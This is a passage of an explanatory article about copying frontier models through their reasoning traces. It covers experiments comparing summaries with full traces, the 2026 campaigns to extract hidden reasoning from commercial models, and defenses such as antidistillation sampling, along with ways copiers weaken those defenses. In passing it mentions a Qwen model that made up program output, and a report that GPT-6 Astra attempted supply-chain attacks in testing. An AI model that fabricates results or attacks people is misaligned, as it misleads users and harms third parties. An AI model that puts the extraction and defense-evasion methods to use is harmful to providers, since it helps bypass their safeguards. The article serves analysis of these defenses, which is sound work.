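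After reinforcement learning, the students trained on expanded summaries performed about as well as those trained on the real traces. On GSM8K, Claude's expanded summaries led to better results than its full traces, while GPT-5 mini's led to slightly worse results.

The summaries in this test revealed much of the reasoning. One example asks for the number of orders in which someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas over a week, one piece a day. GPT-5 mini's summary contains the formula, 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 210, and a second derivation that first chooses days for the apples and then for the oranges. Claude's summary is shorter but also has the formula and the result, so an expander has almost nothing to work out from either summary.

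The questions were also easy for these teachers. Claude's hidden traces had a median length of 175 tokens, or 430 when the researchers set its reasoning effort to the maximum, while the mathematics traces in DeepSeek's collection average about 6,100. The maximum-effort traces produced slightly better students but cost 2.6 times as much to collect.

Stronger teachers did not produce a stronger student here. On the two harder tests, the student averaged 20.7% after learning from Claude's full traces and 19.6% after learning from GPT-5 mini's, slightly less than the 21.5% it reached with the open Qwen teacher. A small formatting choice had an effect of similar size. Students trained on full traces averaged two to three points lower across all three tests when the researchers did not make them begin every response with a thinking section. Such a setup can show that summaries are about as useful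 as short, easy traces, but not what the long traces of a leading model would add.

The result also comes from only one student model. Qwen students scored the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first imitated full traces, expanded summaries or nothing. Some Qwen models improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless, so they are poorly suited to this comparison. Two other small models, Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B, performed too poorly in the summary tests to be informative.

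### How reinforcement learning could close the gap

The explanation Javaheri and colleagues propose depends on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and a model's score on a test is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. After reinforcement learning, one student solves the first very reliably but cannot solve the second. Another student, trained to imitate a teacher, can solve both, but not reliably.

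| | Success on problem 1 | Success on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student after reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Student after imitation | 50% | 20% | 35% | 95% |

The first student is more accurate before reinforcement learning, but more practice will not help it with problem 2 because it never produces a correct attempt to reward. The second student gets problem 2 right at least once in 97% of batches of 16 attempts, so reinforcement learning nearly always has a correct attempt to reward. If training raises its success rate to 90% on both problems, it will be twice as accurate as the first student.

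Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in real Llama, Qwen and Gemma students by sampling 256 answers to every test question and estimating pass@k up to k = 128.

The difference comes from what each method penalizes, which a small calculation makes clear. Imagine a teacher that solves a problem by two methods, using each half the time. Student A uses the first method in 99.9% of its attempts and the second in 0.1%, and is never wrong. Student B uses each method 30% of the time and is wrong the other 40%. For A, the average of −log p that imitation training minimizes is

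½ × (−log 0.999) + ½ × (−log 0.001) ≈ 3.45,

and for B it is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. Imitation therefore favors B, which knows both methods, even though it often fails. A reward for correct answers favors A.

Imitation minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher to the student, a measure of how badly the student's probabilities fit what the teacher writes. Javaheri and colleagues prove that a common form of reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus with weight β for keeping outputs varied, minimizes the same quantity in the other direction, from the student to an ideal teacher. The ideal teacher gives each output x a probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β), where the reward r(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If β is 0.1, the ideal teacher is about 22,000 times as likely to write a given correct output as a given wrong one. Ignoring some correct solutions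 increases this divergence only a little, but writing wrong ones increases it a lot, so the student tends to concentrate on the solutions it already finds.

Reinforcement learning can entrench bad habits. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics tended to answer questions by writing a Python program and making up its output, which was often right. Reinforcement learning alone strengthened this habit, and the model averaged 79.3%. Imitation alone reached 84.7%, because the teacher's traces contained no such programs. This was the only student for which imitation did better.

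On this account, an expanded summary can be worse than the original trace as long as it makes a correct solution possible often enough for reinforcement learning to find it, and reinforcement learning will then remove any clumsiness the summary taught. The researchers call their explanation of the pass@k pattern speculative. They measured pass@k for students trained on full traces but reported no such curves for students trained on expanded summaries. It is therefore still an inference that expanded summaries make correct solutions possible often enough, which is the step that matters most for hidden traces.

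They conclude from this argument that if a provider's visible output contains enough information to rebuild a rough trace, altering that output is unlikely to stop a copier who uses reinforcement learning. They reached a similar view of antidistillation sampling, which alters the text of visible traces. A provider could leave more out, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a copier wants as training data.

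They see more promise in looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, although copiers can spread theirs over many accounts. They also accept some narrow restrictions, such as refusing cybersecurity questions, where the danger may justify the inconvenience. In their view, summaries still have some value because they keep passwords and other sensitive details in a trace from users.

### OpenAI's test on security tasks

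OpenAI published its experiment on November 20, 2026, about two months after the Oxford results. The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning to train two copies of one student model on this work. One copy received the full reasoning traces. The other received the summaries that users see and the final answers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment. Both copies then went through what OpenAI describes as lightweight reinforcement learning.

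OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. The scores below, in percent, come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. The token budget is the amount of output, as weighted by OpenAI, that a student could use during the test.

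| Test and stage of training | Token budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

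With the largest budget, the student trained on full traces led on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. Its lead grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points on ExploitBench and shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro, so its average lead hardly changed.

The result reversed when each student had only about 16,000 tokens, with the student trained on summaries leading by 4.4 points on ExploitBench. This is probably because a student that has imitated long traces writes long traces itself and runs out of tokens. Raising the budget about 32-fold added 22.4 points to the score of the student trained on full traces, but only 8.2 to the other student's. Full traces seem to have taught the student to make use of extra tokens.

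OpenAI concluded that even traces of permitted, defensive work can teach a student model skills that carry over to other tasks, including attacks, and that protecting exact traces limits this transfer. It plans further tests with other students and training methods. But neither student came close to the strongest models. Gooding (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra itself scored 100% on ExploitBench.

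日本時事新聞 does not give the student's score before it learned from the teacher, or its score after reinforcement learning without a teacher, so the value of hiding the traces is unclear. If reinforcement learning alone would have taken the student to 25% on ExploitBench, the summaries taught it almost nothing and hiding the traces worked very well. If the student would have reached only 5%, the summaries provided about two thirds of the benefit of the full traces.

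OpenAI's figures support Javaheri and colleagues on threat models. The student trained on summaries scored 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro right after fine-tuning, so a test that ended there would have made summaries look nearly worthless to a copier. Light reinforcement learning then raised the score to 30.6%. Anthropic's experiment ended after fine-tuning, so a low student score in it would not show that a defense had worked.

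### Why the two results differ

The most important difference may be that the Llama student that caught up learned from expanded summaries, whereas OpenAI's student, according to both news reports, learned from the summaries themselves. When Javaheri and colleagues trained their student on unexpanded summaries, it also finished well behind the student trained on full traces, so the experiments agree in the one condition they share. OpenAI's result therefore applies to a copier who trains on summaries without expanding them, though expanding them is cheap.

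The tasks also differed, and the mathematics students needed only short responses. Their limit was 2,048 tokens, and during reinforcement learning the researchers found that it cut nothing off and that raising it to 8,192 made no difference. OpenAI's student with full traces also had no advantage when its budget was small. The advantage appeared on long tasks with a large budget, which the mathematics experiments did not include.

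Long tasks are also harder to summarize than the fruit problem, whose steps all fit in a paragraph. A paragraph about a long task can't include every file an agent inspected, every idea it abandoned and why. Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to work on long coding tasks too, because an agent produces many visible intermediate outputs. They may be right, but an expander would have to invent much more of the reasoning between those outputs, and a weak model cannot invent an expert's reasons for abandoning one approach and trying another.

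OpenAI's tests also required more transfer. Its student models trained on defensive work and were tested on carrying out attacks, while the Llama students trained and were tested on similar mathematics problems. A summary may teach a model to solve a familiar type of problem without teaching it the general approach that a different type requires.

Student size could also matter. The students in the Oxford reinforcement-learning runs had at most 3 billion parameters, while OpenAI's was almost certainly much larger, given how well it used a budget of half a million tokens. A small student may be unable to benefit from a full trace, as Li, Yue and colleagues found with long traces. But student size cannot be the main explanation for the open-model result, because that teacher's traces were short, ordinary worked solutions that a small student could follow.

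The amount of reinforcement learning is the explanation with the least support. A longer run than OpenAI's light one might have closed the gap, but even the light run multiplied one student's score by 20, and it narrowed the gap on one test while widening it on the other. In the mathematics experiments, a second round of imitation and reinforcement learning opened a small gap on the harder tests. If the pass@k explanation is correct, more reinforcement learning will close the gap only on problems that both students can already solve occasionally, and will widen it on problems that only the student with full traces ever solves.

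### An experiment that would decide

OpenAI could settle much of this by adding two students to its experiment, one that learns from expanded summaries and one trained with reinforcement learning alone. It should then keep training all four until their scores stop rising, and test them with both small and large token budgets.

If the student with expanded summaries matched the student with full traces at the largest budget, expansion would explain the disagreement, and hiding traces would offer little protection even on long security tasks. If it still did worse, the full traces must contain something that an expander cannot restore from a summary. Measuring pass@k just before reinforcement learning would show whether the student with expanded summaries lacked the ability to solve some problems at all.

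Running the same four students on short mathematics problems would separate the effect of the task from the effect of student size. If a large student also learned equally well from full traces and expanded summaries on these problems, the long tasks would explain OpenAI's gap. If it still learned more from full traces, the Llama student's small size would be the better explanation for the Oxford result.

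Someone outside the company could run a version of this with a strong open model as the teacher, hiding its traces from some of the students, as Zhang and colleagues did with R1. The main obstacle is the cost of reinforcement learning on long tasks, which also limited Javaheri and colleagues to small models.

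## The 2026 campaigns to extract hidden reasoning

The experiments so far assume that a provider can keep its traces hidden. In 2026, researchers and outside operators recovered protected traces through commercial interfaces, and the providers then changed their systems. Nearly everything known about the scale of these leaks comes from the providers.

### The accusations of February

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

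| Company | Exchanges | What the accounts wanted | Main grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replacements for politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

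Only part of this traffic was aimed at collecting reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude write step-by-step reasoning for answers that were already complete. These explanations are usable as training data, but they were written after the fact and differ from the hidden trace. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct the hidden traces. Anthropic does not say whether Moonshot succeeded.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This makes the totals somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to a campaign. Requests from an engineer using Claude to write software may look a lot like requests from someone collecting coding data. But Anthropic also saw variations of one prompt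 arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which is harder to explain as ordinary use.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. It described the kinds of evidence it had but did not show the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

Earlier that month, Google's report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had described more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google said its systems had recognized the attack while it was under way but, as CNAS points out, did not name the actors. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get access to American models, and the law and policy site Just Security treats this disclosure as corroborating Anthropic's account. OpenAI had been making similar allegations since the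 release of R1.

### OpenAI's July campaign and the September advisory

The operation against OpenAI began with low-level activity on July 1. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that technology could solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Over the next two days, OpenAI recorded 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit a pattern of attempts to extract reasoning. By July 28 there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation that day. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) takes these figures from a report OpenAI published on September 30.

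At the peak, each user sent only four such prompts on average, far too few for a per-account limit to catch. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 attempts produced a trace. If all of them did, the operators collected 16 times as many traces as s1 used.

OpenAI stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. It said only that the activity was "consistent with" adversarial distillation. OpenAI could see that someone was extracting reasoning, but it could not see whether a rival was training a model on it.

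OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) went further, reporting an allegation of wide-scale distillation by Moonshot. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its narrower claim, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, had listed the grounds for its own claims in February.

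In August, after OpenAI had shut down the July operation, outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to the company. Banning the operators' accounts had evidently not removed every weakness of this kind. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that the operators used. It says other companies' models have the same vulnerability, and it shared information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

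The US government made a broader accusation on September 8, between the July campaign and OpenAI's report on it. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, AA26-251A, accused six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A policy center at Fudan University (2026) had already argued in May that American companies and officials were politicizing an accepted industry practice.

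The Chinese side is right that distillation is common and that American companies do it too, but the complaint is mostly about how the developers got the data. Toner (2026), who testified to the US Senate in April, treated the practice as a breach of the companies' contract terms, a lesser charge than theft and easier to support. Neither side has published enough evidence to establish whether particular companies ran the fraudulent accounts.

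Moonshot has said little. When it faced another accusation in July, over its Kimi K3 model, it did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. Anthropic has also accused Alibaba of running 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts over six weeks, or about 27 a day for each account, roughly what one busy programmer might send.

### What the reported improvements count

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported large improvements in the autumn. OpenAI's figures come from internal tests in which six attacker models tried to obtain protected reasoning. For reasoning behind earlier requests, 日本時事新聞 reports an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to the Chinese news site DoNews. The last two columns below convert the rates into the average number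 of attempts needed for one success.

| Reasoning the attacker wants | Success before | Success after | Attempts needed before | Attempts needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | about 2 | 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | about 4 | about 110 |

The 0.9% success rate matters more than the 0.2% reported in most headlines, because a copier would use whichever method works best. At that rate, collecting 1,000 traces would take about 110,000 attempts, up from about 2,000 when two attempts per trace were enough. OpenAI would have many chances to notice the accounts and ban them.

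This assumes that real attackers do no better than the six models. An average over known attacks is a poor guide to how well a new one will work, and the July method was new. The starting figure is also a little worrying, because more than half of the test attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded even though it came out in September, after the July campaign and the researchers' August report. The tests may have left out some of the protections that surround the model in the commercial service, but this isn't clear from the news reports.

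On October 12, Anthropic reported "early evidence" from real traffic that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to a Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which is now 10 to 100 times lower.

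Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if a distiller switched to a method that Anthropic did not recognize, the total would fall and the defenses would appear to have improved. Even if the estimate is right, the traces that distillers still collect could be useful. Someone who used to collect a million traces would now get between 10,000 and 100,000, at least ten times as many as s1 used.

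OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their own defenses, but the results are not comparable because OpenAI measured how often a test attack works, while Anthropic estimated how much text real attackers still get. Neither measured how good a student model attackers could train on the data they still get, which is what matters most to a copier.

### Defenses around the hidden trace

Hiding the reasoning trace, even perfectly, protects only one of the things a copier wants. DeepSeek's accounts also used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the student model generates its own reasoning and training doesn't require Claude's. Anthropic says other prompts were meant to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks, which also require no hidden text.

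The benefit of hiding traces also varies with the subject. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared several defenses that alter or withhold a teacher's output. Removing the chain of thought cut a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not affect its ability to generate code. Anthropic's own test did find a difference in programming, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarized traces. The results may differ because fixing a bug in a large project takes more planning than writing a short function. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much it learned from the summaries.

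The providers have therefore added defenses that apply to the whole account. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts are linked, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and has banned tens of thousands of them, some within two hours of their first attack. OpenAI bans whole networks of accounts at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI removes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the rate rose sharply over the summer. A single reseller may control 20,000 accounts and can replace banned ones within hours, so bans are unlikely to end a campaign. OpenAI says it aims to make copiers collect less, more slowly and at a higher price.

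Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block. Anthropic says the filter against reasoning extraction wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. At that rate, a customer who sends 100,000 ordinary requests a day could still pay for up to 100 wrongly blocked requests daily. Some developers also had to rewrite their software, because API accounts created after August 31 cannot edit Claude's conversation history with the newest models.

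These measures also cost the provider money, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic. A less scrupulous provider, or one with less money, could keep the business. Anthropic therefore argues that other companies should adopt similar defenses, since copiers blocked from Claude will move to a model with weaker protection.

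Anthropic shares technical indicators of an attack with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, so a network that one company discovers may not be able to move to another undetected. The joint advisory also recommends such sharing, as well as broad detection and changes to the answers that suspected copiers receive.

For the most dangerous subjects, a provider can refuse the question or restrict who may ask it, so the copier gets neither the trace nor the answer. But a provider could not restrict ordinary programming this way without losing most of its customers. Toner similarly argues that companies have to weigh preventing misuse in general against easy access, and that their layered defenses have had mixed success.

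### How much copying explains rivals' progress

This effort is worthwhile only if copying helps rivals substantially, and Anthropic believes it does. In February it wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that people who overlook this wrongly conclude that export controls on chips have failed. This argument supports Anthropic's long-standing position in favor of those controls, though that does not make it wrong. CNAS also discusses adversarial distillation as part of a Chinese effort to overcome a growing shortage of computing power.

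In Just Security, the cybersecurity expert Dmitri Alperovitch calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that people overstate its effect, because a developer still needs to know how to do the rest of the training. The Frontier Model Forum says that a student model's gains also depend on computing power.

The February figures partly support both sides. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only a quarter of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that it generated with its own model for the R1 students. They are unlikely to have transformed its next model, although they could have helped with a particular weakness. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, at a guess of 1,000 tokens each, would come to 13 billion tokens, three times the size of DeepSeek's whole collection.

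The volume of harvested data is a poor measure of its benefit, as s1 showed. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the data, which only the accused companies could do. Until one of them does, the evidence on general reasoning seems to fit Lambert's position better, because DeepSeek's published method works without a closed teacher. Anthropic's position is more plausible for specialized work such as cybersecurity. Anthropic says that another Chinese developer, Zhipu, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and OpenAI's comparison of traces and summaries found that traces had a real advantage on such tasks.

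Most of the traffic that Anthropic counted was aimed at code and tool use, so hidden traces can account for only part of whatever copying contributed. Still, some operators went to considerable trouble to get them. Moonshot turned to Claude's traces in a later phase of its campaign even though it could already get traces from open models, presumably because it expected to gain something from Claude's that it could not get from the free ones.

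## Antidistillation sampling and other ways to make visible traces teach less

A provider that hides its traces from copiers also hides them from honest customers. With antidistillation, the provider instead shows a trace but alters it so that a student model learns less from it. A programmer whose agent deleted the wrong file could still read the model's reasoning. The idea is plausible because people and student models seem to use different features of a trace. In the experiments on damaged traces, for example, a student could learn from steps full of wrong numbers, which would be useless to a person checking the answer.

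### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method. A language model normally samples each token from the probabilities it computes. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities toward tokens that would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

The provider does not know which student model a copier will use, so it estimates the harm on a proxy student, a small model it chooses itself. In the experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the actual student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The experiments therefore tested whether harm to one model carries over to another.

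The provider also chooses a task to protect and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on it, which is high when the proxy gives correct solutions a low probability. Let θ be the proxy's weights and p(x; θ) the probability it gives to a candidate token x. One small training step on x would change the weights to θ + η∇log p(x; θ), where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which the token's log-probability rises fastest. The effect on the loss is

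Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ).

If Δ(x) is positive, training on x makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then picks x with a probability proportional to

exp(log P(x)/τ + λΔ(x)),

where P(x) is the teacher's own probability for x, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ is the strength of the defense.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1%. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first, 0.5 for the second and 5 for the third, the new probabilities are about 31%, 56% and 13%. The second token is a reasonable alternative, so choosing it does little damage to the text. The third, which the teacher would almost never have written, now appears about one time in eight.

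Computing Δ exactly would be far too slow. A model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, and each one would need its own training step and a new measurement of the loss, every time the teacher wrote a token. Savani and colleagues avoid this with a standard result from calculus. For a very small η, Δ(x)/η is the inner product of two gradients, ∇ℓ(θ) and ∇log p(x; θ). The same inner product also gives the rate at which log p(x) changes as the weights move in the direction of ∇ℓ(θ). The provider can therefore compute ∇ℓ(θ) once, save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction, and use the finite difference

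Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

in place of Δ(x), with ε around 0.0001.

The second copy is slightly worse at the task than the first, so a token counts as harmful if the second copy assigns it a higher probability than the first does. Each copy computes the probabilities of all candidate tokens at once, so each token the teacher generates requires only two extra runs of a small model.

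### What the teacher loses

In Savani and colleagues' tests of antidistillation sampling, the teacher could still score 70% while its traces left the student worse than before training. Raising the temperature also makes traces bad for students, but doing the same damage that way lowered the teacher's score to 20%.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) used the same three models with a weaker setting. On GSM8K, the defense lowered the teacher's score from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. On MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, the teacher's score fell from 62% to 61% and the student's from 15% to 9%. The defense also made the teacher take about three times as long on GSM8K and almost four times as long on MATH.

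The teacher's score does not show whether its reasoning is still readable. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, one published trace about saving up for a wallet reads almost normally. At 71%, a trace about a painter's sales begins with strings of unrelated words, followed by a statement that the model cannot help with sales calculations because it handles XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another). The model then solves the problem correctly. That would satisfy a customer who needed only the answer, but anyone checking the reasoning would probably stop trusting the model.

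### Changing the model, the wording or the order

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead retrain only the teacher's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. The training keeps the teacher's text correct but pushes its probabilities away from those of several proxy students everywhere except in the final answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher kept or improved its scores, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama student trained on its output did far worse. The retrained layer adds no time to each response, and a provider can swap it in and out. But the altered reasoning can be hard to follow. One published trace contains the phrase "savings account vertical straight line" in the middle of an otherwise plausible calculation.

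A provider can also leave the teacher unchanged and have another model rewrite each finished trace. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter. They trained proxy students on the rewritten traces and used the students' scores to guide the next proposals. The best instructions kept student accuracy below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, and the largest reduction was 61.3%.

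The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected its mistakes. The rewriter, GPT-OSS-120B, was about 17 times the size of the 7-billion-parameter teacher. A leading provider protecting its best model would probably not get the same gain, because it has no stronger model to make the corrections.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PART, a method meant to keep everything a reader needs in a reasoning trace. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", then moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it.

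The reason for removing self-talk is that students learn most from tokens to which they gave a low probability. If a student gives the correct token a probability p and one other token all the rest, the squared size of the gradient at the model's output is 2(1 − p)². This is 0.02 when p is 90% and 1.62, or 81 times as large, when p is 10%. Self-talk tokens tend to have low probabilities, so they influence training heavily even though they contain little information about the problem. Putting conclusions before their derivations doesn't trouble a reader, since mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it, but a student trained on that order learns to write a conclusion before working it out.

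PART lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student's score on AIME 2024 from 54.2% to 46.9%. The reordering is probably the more damaging step, because in the earlier experiments on damaged traces, removing every sentence with a word like "wait" lowered a student's score by only 3.3 points. When 31 people each compared two altered traces with the originals, they mostly found the altered versions about as informative. A small model does the rewriting, which adds about 4% to the computation.

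The protection is modest, though. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone. A copier could get almost the same result by fine-tuning on about 17,000 PART traces, and could then train the model further with reinforcement learning.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) delete a few important sentences instead of rewriting the whole trace. Their method, TARS, looks for thought anchors, which are sentences that the model's attention keeps returning to much later in the trace. It removes up to 30 of them, first expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks.

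Because TARS edits the trace after the teacher has finished, the teacher's MATH score stayed at 54.7% at every setting. Antidistillation sampling lowered it to between 53.8% and 40.2%, depending on the strength. On MATH, two of the three students did worse as TARS removed more sentences, but the third barely changed. TARS had no effect on students on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. It also made traces less coherent. A language model rated the original MATH traces 4.6 out of 5, those with five deletions 4.3, and those with thirty 2.6.

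PART and TARS both remove signs of doubt from traces, on the grounds that such signs add little to the solution. But for some customers, they are the most useful parts of a trace. For example, a programmer looking for the point where an agent went wrong would want to see that the model was unsure which file to delete.

### Students that choose what to learn from

The tests above assume that a copier asks each question once and trains on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues let the student give more weight to the useful ones. They describe the contest as a game in which v(x, y) measures how much a student gains from training on output y to question x. The teacher's best response is to multiply its original probability for y by exp(−λv), and the student's best response is to multiply the weight of y in its training by exp(ηv), where η now controls how selective the student is. (In both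 cases, the results are then rescaled to add up to one.)

If both sides used the same v and η equaled λ, the two factors would cancel, and the student would in effect train on the unprotected distribution. In practice they cancel only partly, because each side estimates v with its own model and the student can reweight only the traces it has collected. But the student can estimate v with nearly the same gradient calculation that the defender uses, as long as it has some problems with known solutions. This calculation gave a low weight to one poisoned trace that repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

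The table compares a student that weights all traces equally with one that reweights them. It also includes Product-of-Experts, a defense that Allouah and colleagues derived from the same game and that needs less computation. This method multiplies the teacher's token probabilities, raised to the power 1 − γ, by a proxy student's, raised to the power γ. It therefore makes tokens less likely when the teacher gives them a much higher probability than the proxy does. All scores are rounded percentages.

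| Test and defense | Teacher | Equal weights | Reweighted | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points, but lowered the score of the student that reweighted its traces by only five. It also lowered the teacher's score by five points. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what a copier could recover, because their student was trained without new queries or rewritten traces.

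### What counts as breaking a defense

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that any claim that such a defense is effective or broken must specify what the copier can do. They describe a copier by how many queries it can make, how many different questions it has, and which features of the interface it can use. They set no limit on computation the copier does on its own machines, since the provider cannot restrict it.

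They tested antidistillation sampling with 5,231 GSM8K questions and the original models, at strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Training on some of the defended traces had left the student below its untrained score. Deleting repeated passages from the traces was enough to bring the student above that score at every strength. This needed no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defense worked.

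They then let the copier ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five strengths. Honest customers also have to repeat questions when a defense makes the teacher less accurate, so Libon and colleagues propose giving the copier the same allowance. If the teacher had a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, a customer would need about 1.4 attempts per question on average. A stronger defense causes more errors, which justifies a larger allowance. At the higher strengths, this allowance also let the student recover nearly all of its lost accuracy.

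Some interfaces let the customer write the beginning of the model's response. When the researchers began every response with the word "First", the student gained about five more points. DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the copier follows distillation with reinforcement learning. Their student was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the teacher was three times that size. They tried three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. Immediately after distillation, the students trained on the altered traces did worse than the one trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with the clean-trace student, and they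 did better than a student that had never had a teacher. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher itself performed very badly. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product.

This test is less conclusive than it looks because clean traces gave this small Qwen student an advantage of only about 1.3 points after reinforcement learning, so a defense had very little to remove. The Llama student, which gained about six points from a teacher, would have been a better choice. The result still supports testing defenses after reinforcement learning, but it does not show how much of a large advantage would survive poisoning.

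### Whether a copier can undo the changes

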